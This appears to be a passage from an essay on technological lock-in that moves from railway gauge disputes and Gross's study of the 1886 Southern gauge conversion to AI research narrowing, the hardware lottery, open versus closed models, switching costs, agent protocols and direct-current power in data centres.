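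Different railway gauges have cost far more. In the 1850s, every break of gauge on an American route delayed freight by a full day while workers moved it from one train to another. Railroads later used steam hoists to lift each car and change its wheels, but this required yards full of spare wheels, and the mismatched cars had to run slowly and could tip over on curves. Gross (2019) found in *Collusive Investments in Technological Compatibility* that one southern railroad spent $33,355 on its breaks of gauge in 1885, equal to 21% of its net income, without counting delays or lost business. Puffert points out in *Tracks across Continents, Paths through History* (2009) that breaks of gauge are still expensive in India and Australia.

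Most early builders expected their lines to serve only local traffic, so they saw little reason to agree on a gauge. A few saw value in incompatibility, and in two North American cases they chose an unusual gauge partly to keep control of a region's traffic, but the gauge mostly kept other traffic out. Klein (2010), in *Lock-In, Path Dependence, and Efficiency*, quotes a review by Dan Bogart, who says Puffert's history disproves the idea that builders had perfect foresight but also shows that they understood increasing returns and tried to exploit them.

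In Britain, Isambard Kingdom Brunel chose a gauge of seven feet for the Great Western Railway. He wanted faster and steadier trains and expected to exchange little traffic with other companies. By 1845 the breaks between lines of different gauges had become a public issue, and Parliament ordered an inquiry. Brunel's locomotives did better in the trials, but Stephenson's gauge already had several times the mileage. The Gauge Act of 1846 required new passenger lines in Great Britain to use Stephenson's gauge unless Parliament made an exception. Parliament accepted what may have been the poorer gauge because it wanted a common one. The Great Western could keep its existing track and did not finish converting until 1892.

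Puffert used a computer model to study why some regions end up with one gauge and others with several. Builders lay 256 local lines on a grid in random order, choosing a broad or narrow gauge for each. In the basic version, an engineer's own preference adds at most 0.5 to the value of a gauge. Each neighbouring line with that gauge adds 1, and each line in the connected network of that gauge adds 0.08, so a single neighbour usually determines the choice. Once the grid is full, any line can be converted to the other gauge at a cost of 10.

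The lines ended up with a single gauge in 79% of 1,600 runs. In another version, three-quarters of the builders preferred the narrow gauge, but every line still ended up with the broad one in about 5% of runs. A common gauge therefore need not be the one most builders preferred. The model has no mountains, cities or main routes, so these percentages are not estimates for any real country.

Companies may fail to convert even when it would pay, because they would have to agree to do it together. One run ended with 176 broad-gauge lines and 80 narrow-gauge ones. If a narrow-gauge line on the border, with three neighbours of each gauge, converted alone, it would join a network with 96 more lines and gain about 7.7, less than the cost of 10. If all 80 converted together, each would gain access to 176 more lines, worth about 14, which is more than the cost.

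Australia's colonies failed to reach such an agreement. In the early 1850s New South Wales persuaded Victoria and South Australia to adopt a gauge of 5 feet 3 inches, then hired a new engineer and changed to Stephenson's gauge. Victoria had already ordered equipment and appealed to the British government, which refused to intervene. Fixing the problem in 1853 would have cost between £15,000 and £20,000. By 1913 the estimate was £12.1 million, and the state governments were still arguing over how to share the bill. This comes close to a third-degree loss, though governments caused it rather than a market. The danger was already known from Britain's own dispute and the remedy was cheap, although in 1853 the colonies' lines were still a long way from meeting.

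Private railroads in the American South managed to convert together. They used a five-foot gauge, while most of the country used Stephenson's. Beginning on 31 May 1886, their workers moved one rail three inches inwards along 13,000 miles of track in about 36 hours. The new gauge of 4 feet 9 inches was close enough to Stephenson's for trains to run through. By Gross's estimate, the work cost at least $1.2 million, or about $31 million in today's money.

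Many of these railroads belonged to a cartel, the Southern Railway and Steamship Association, which fixed prices and divided traffic. Its members agreed on the conversion at meetings in 1885 and 1886. Gross used the cartel's records for 52 routes from northern ports to southern cities, covering three years before the conversion and four years after. He compared freight that went all the way by rail with freight that went partly by steamship and so avoided the breaks of gauge. He also compared short routes with long ones, because changing trains at the border was a larger part of the cost of a short journey.

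Rail traffic rose by about 50% on the shortest route, 500 miles, and steamship traffic fell by about 30%. The effect disappeared at roughly 700 to 750 miles. Total shipments grew no faster on short routes than on long ones, and the cartel did not lower its prices. This comparison could miss an equal increase on every route, and the records end in 1890, so trade may have grown more than Gross could detect. Investors expected the railroads to profit. By the end of June, shares in the Louisville and Nashville, the South's largest railroad, had risen 17 percentage points more than would be expected from the rest of the market.

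Gross argues that the cartel made the conversion possible by giving the railroads a place to agree on it and keeping prices high enough to recover the cost. In his model, railroads that competed on price would have had to pass all the savings from converting on to customers, so none would have paid to convert. The traffic records cannot be used to test this, because they contain no comparable group of railroads without a cartel. Two large lines had already converted by themselves, the Illinois Central in 1881 and the Mobile and Ohio in 1885. Gross accepts that the rest might have followed without the cartel, though perhaps later and more slowly.

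## How writers apply these cases to AI

Writers on AI have used the reactor case more carefully than the other three. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos cite Cowan in *A narrowing of AI research?* (2022) when they ask whether researchers settled too early on deep learning, in which a network of simple connected units learns patterns from large amounts of data. In the 1950s researchers wrote logical rules for machines to follow, and in the 1980s they tried to write down what human experts knew. Deep learning overtook these methods in the 2010s.

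Klinger and colleagues, who first circulated their paper in 2020, write that military demand locked the nuclear industry into a design less suitable for civilian use. They go further than Cowan, who conceded that he could not prove light water inferior, but their worry about AI doesn't depend on the claim about reactors. They describe lock-in as a process where a powerful but flawed design gains momentum, researchers explore fewer alternatives, and people regret the choice once the flaws become clear. They look for the momentum and the loss of alternatives, but have no evidence about regret.

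### Did AI research narrow?

The data came from arXiv, a website where researchers post papers, usually before peer review. Klinger and colleagues downloaded 1.84 million papers posted up to August 2020, picked out those on AI, and used a statistical model to sort the words in their abstracts into about 560 usable topics. They then measured diversity in three ways.

"Balance" depends on how evenly the papers are spread over the topics. The Weitzman measure adds up how different the topics are from one another, regardless of the number of papers, so a few papers on an unusual subject can keep it high. The Rao-Stirling measure combines balance and difference by multiplying the shares of each pair of topics by the distance between them. With two topics at a distance of 1, an even split gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and a split of 90 to 10 gives 0.09.

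Balance and Rao-Stirling diversity rose strongly after 2012 and stayed roughly flat from 2017. The Weitzman measure rose and levelled off earlier. One version of it fell in 2020, perhaps because the data covered only part of that year. Other ways of choosing the papers and sorting the topics gave broadly similar results, with a decline in some versions. Klinger and colleagues describe stagnation and, in places, narrowing, but most of the curves show only stagnation. By the balance and Rao-Stirling measures, AI research was still more diverse in 2020 than when deep learning took off.

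These measures also don't match the reactor case, which is about rival designs. The study's topics include advertising, medical scans and pandemics. If deep learning displaced every other method in all three fields, topic diversity would not fall, and it might rise as the method reached new fields.

The paper also attributes some of the narrowing to companies. In repeated samples of 1,000 papers, research involving companies was less diverse on every measure. It also received more citations, an average of 26 per paper against 14, so it may have influenced what others studied. The evidence is weaker for individual organisations. After adjusting for how much each one published, the difference in diversity between companies and other institutions is clearly distinguishable from zero in only five of 18 regressions, although the paper's table marks all 18 as statistically significant. Some universities,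 including MIT and Stanford, had among the narrowest research profiles.

Newer evidence points more clearly towards concentration. In *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) took the ten most distinctive keywords from each of 7.2 million computer science abstracts. They used the Gini coefficient to measure how unequally these words were used each year. It is 0 when every word is equally common and approaches 1 when a few dominate. The coefficient barely changed between 1990 and 2017, then rose from 0.26 to 0.33 by 2025. AI's share of computer science papers grew from 40% to more than 55% between 2017 and 2025.

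Lu and colleagues argue that each breakthrough uses up the variety of ideas from which researchers would have built the next one. However, some of the increase in concentration may come from computer scientists moving into AI, which would not make AI research itself narrower. Lu and colleagues also found that AI research kept producing more new ideas than the rest of computer science and abandoning fewer. They found that the stock of active ideas has begun to shrink since large language models took off, but say the period is too short for a firm conclusion.

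Even if AI research has narrowed, that could be a good thing. The OECD's *Is there a narrowing of AI research?*, an essay summarising the work of Klinger and colleagues, concedes that concentration may have spared researchers some dead ends.

### What the success of deep learning can settle

Klinger and colleagues listed several weaknesses of deep learning, including its unreliability in situations unlike its training data and its heavy use of computing power. Despite these weaknesses, the method did not soon stall. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (Schieferdecker, 2026) describes systems based on deep learning that by late 2026 could plan, write, test and correct software over many steps, which made them far more capable than the systems people were criticising in 2020.

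But light water reactors work well too, and Cowan asked whether another reactor type would have worked better. In his slot machine model, a player who keeps winning on one arm learns nothing about the others. To answer his question for AI, we would need to know what another approach could have done with the same money, chips and talented people, and nobody has tested that.

The comparison with reactors is weaker in other respects. Deep learning was the neglected option for decades, while researchers gave rule-based systems a long trial. Testing a new AI method on a small scale costs far less than building a power station, although the advantages of some methods, including deep learning, appear only on a large scale. Researchers can also combine methods, whereas a utility had to choose one type of reactor for each plant. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, used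 deep learning together with an older technique for searching through possible moves.

The worry about lock-in is stronger because no company owns deep learning as a whole or any of the broad alternatives to it, so nobody can subsidize a neglected approach and be sure of collecting the profits. Klinger and colleagues cite a model by the economist Daron Acemoglu in which researchers do better by improving the dominant technology, even though everyone would benefit if some of them kept working on an alternative. The same gap between private and public benefit discouraged a second trial of a promising reactor.

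A government could fund the alternatives, but it would have to know which ones. Klinger and colleagues list this as an obstacle, along with the small size of public research budgets compared with those of the large technology companies. They say they lack the evidence to recommend particular measures with confidence. So they give a reason to suspect a remediable loss, but they don't estimate its size or what it would cost to avoid.

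### The hardware lottery

Hooker (2020) introduced the term "hardware lottery" for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than its rivals. By the 1980s, researchers had worked out many of the main ideas behind neural networks, the family of methods that includes deep learning, but their computers were too slow to show what those ideas could do. Neural networks succeeded in the 2010s, when graphics processors, developed for video games, turned out to be very good at the necessary calculations.

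Both sides of the lock-in debate can use this history. Progress on neural networks was delayed for decades for reasons that had little to do with their merits, but researchers changed course once suitable chips arrived. In Liebowitz and Margolis's terms, the delay looks mostly like a second-degree loss. Hardly anyone in 1990 could have known that chips for games would revive an unfashionable method, and nobody has shown that building special chips for it then would have been worth the money.

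Hooker worries that changing course is becoming more expensive as chips become more specialized. One of her examples is the capsule network, an image-recognition design meant to cope better with objects seen from different angles. It relies on operations that run badly on chips designed mainly for multiplying large tables of numbers, so a disappointing result may be due to the chip as much as the idea.

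Chips have owners, however, so a company that believed in a neglected method could design a chip for it and profit from both. Liebowitz and Margolis would expect this kind of escape from lock-in. But the company, like the owner of technology B in Arthur's table, would have to believe in the method before anyone had shown that it worked at scale.

*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) applies the hardware lottery to the transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. It suggests that chips optimized for transformers could lead researchers to neglect text diffusion, which repeatedly refines a rough version of a whole passage instead of adding one word at a time. The example is awkward because developers usually build text diffusion models from transformers and run them on the same chips. Google demonstrated a text diffusion model in May 2025.

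Habits can lock in a technology, just as chips can. In *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025) argue that the dominant AI methods, which need enormous computing power, shape university courses, industry standards and research priorities, which then favour those methods further. But they point out that the Chinese company DeepSeek matched comparable models with a fraction of the computing. DeepSeek's models are also transformers, so developers can evidently remove some of the waste without changing the basic design.

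Schieferdecker extends Hooker's idea to a "software engineering lottery". AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps with little supervision, now do a growing share of programming. Schieferdecker argues that which kinds of agent succeed will depend partly on the skills, code and tools that companies already have, and wants Europe to support open interfaces and research into alternative designs before standards settle. The chapter uses Arthur's theory to explain how lock-in could happen, but it gives no example of a better kind of agent that lost to a worse one, so it doesn't show that lock-in has done any harm.

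### Open and closed models

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, while the developer of a closed model keeps the trained parameters and sells access. In July 2026 Adrian Cox, an analyst at Deutsche Bank, compared the rivalry between open and closed models to the contests between direct and alternating current and between VHS and Betamax. Cox argued that VHS won because JVC licensed it widely and a self-reinforcing market grew up around it, according to *The war between competing AI models could end up more like Apple* (Ma, 2026). Open models could similarly succeed by being cheap, widely available and good enough.

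Ma's article adds that Betamax "was considered the superior technology". Some people did think so, but neither format had a lasting advantage in picture quality. Cox's claim about licensing is better supported, since licensing did help VHS.

A shortage of compatible rental tapes finally drove Betamax out of the market, but that shortage has no obvious counterpart in the choice between open and closed AI models. A user can put the same question to either kind of model and read the answer. If open models win because they are cheaper, ordinary price competition would explain the result without a network effect.

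JVC also owned VHS and could choose its licensees. The developer of an open-weight model gives up much of that control when it publishes the parameters, which makes it harder to recover the cost of attracting early users. Other companies may have better reasons to promote open models. Nvidia sells the chips that run both open and closed models, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in the same week that the world needs both. Nvidia also signed a letter supporting open models, together with Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

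Cox forecast that open and closed models would coexist, as Apple's phones do with those that run Google's Android. Open models would hold down the prices of closed ones, and closed models would continue to set the standard for quality and safety. Electric current is a better precedent for this than video formats, because converters let companies use both alternating and direct current for decades.

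### The cost of changing models

Whether AI customers become locked in depends on how much it costs them to switch. In their 2026 essay *Up the Stack*, Narayanan and Kapur argue that switching between models costs very little. At least three companies sell leading models that perform about equally well, and routing tools let a customer's software send requests to any of them. These tools are a gateway technology, as the rotary converter was, but they are far cheaper.

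Narayanan and Kapur expect lock-in to come from the products built around AI models. A company that has used one AI assistant for years will have built up saved conversations, indexed documents and working routines that may not transfer to a competitor's product. Long contracts and prepaid credits make leaving even harder. In the extreme case, an AI "digital worker" that helps every team would hold so much of a company's unwritten knowledge that the company effectively could not stop using it.

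Schieferdecker describes the same danger in programming. A company may fit its tests, tools and programmers' skills to one model, then find it expensive to switch even if another model writes better code. The chapter's precedent is cloud computing, which is a closer match than video recorders or railways. Incompatible interfaces and the difficulty of moving data made cloud customers dependent on their suppliers.

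These are predictions based on how business software has worked, not measurements of what customers have paid to switch AI suppliers. They also concern a different kind of lock-in from the one that favoured VHS, because companies could each be stuck with an AI supplier without all being stuck with the same one. Narayanan and Kapur find little sign so far of the network effects that would push everybody towards one supplier. OpenAI's store for customized versions of ChatGPT was unsuccessful, and Anthropic's plugins do not yet create meaningful switching costs. Some of the strongest attachment has been personal. OpenAI brought back GPT-4o after users who liked its manner protested.

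The same essay also uses railways and electricity to argue that companies that build infrastructure seldom keep much of the value it creates. Narayanan and Kapur think that competition will likewise reduce the profits of companies that sell only access to models, giving them a strong reason to make their other products hard to leave. Their colleague Mihir Kshirsagar thinks that regulation, more than competition, held down the profits of the railways and electricity companies. Either way, this lock-in would come from a deliberate business strategy rather than the small accidents in Arthur's model. Customers can therefore anticipate it, and large ones can refuse to sign a contract unless it lets them take their data elsewhere.

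### Railway gauges, agent protocols and power for data centres

*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026), a paper on AI risk, uses railway gauges to argue that early decisions about AI could have lasting effects. Jedlička says the Gauge Act of 1846 settled Britain's gauge dispute and the Union's victory in the American Civil War did much to establish the same gauge in the United States. Both claims oversimplify the history, since the Great Western still had some broad track in 1892 and most southern railroads did not convert until 21 years after the war.

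Jedlička calls such analogies "mainly heuristic" and applies them to many choices, including model designs, training data and whether to release a model openly. The paper suggests that these choices may leave "foundational imprints" on later systems. Its examples include Chinese models that refuse to discuss some political subjects and Grok, which Elon Musk's company xAI promoted as "anti-woke". These cases show that developers and governments can shape today's models, but not that the effects will be impossible to undo later. Developers regularly train new models anyway, whereas railways had to move their rails specifically to change gauge.

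Jedlička also doubts that Europe, China and the United States will agree on common rules for AI. Separate rules would be more like a break of gauge, because a developer might have to adapt its model for each market.

Agents that could not exchange information would be even closer to the case of railway gauges. Developers are trying to prevent this with protocols, which are shared rules for sending messages. Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol in November 2024 so that models could use outside tools and data. In April 2025 Google announced Agent2Agent, which lets agents give one another tasks, and presented it as a complement to Anthropic's protocol. On this view the two protocols do different jobs, as a railway's gauge and its signals do. Protocols that do the same job can compete, as IBM's did with Agent2Agent until the two projects merged later that year.

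Even then, a program can support two protocols at once, and a software translator costs almost nothing to copy, unlike the equipment that railways needed at a break of gauge. Translation can still lose an important feature, such as a limit on what an agent may do, if the other protocol has no way to express it. Open protocols also affect who profits. Narayanan and Kapur think that if the software coordinating a company's agents remains open and easy to replace, customers may get more of the value and the AI labs less.

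The choice between direct and alternating current is a practical question again in data centres. Chips run on direct current, but the grid supplies alternating current, so every data centre has to convert it. In May 2025 Nvidia announced plans to distribute power inside data centres as direct current at 800 volts from 2027, for racks of computers that would each use a megawatt or more. Existing racks distributed power at about 54 volts. Delivering a megawatt takes about 18,500 amps at 54 volts but only 1,250 at 800 volts, which would cut heat loss in the same conductor by a factor of about 220.

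Nvidia's plan leaves the grid as it is, so it would not reverse Edison's defeat. Alternating current would still arrive at the data centre, and converters there would turn it into direct current, as rotary converters once did for Edison's old networks.
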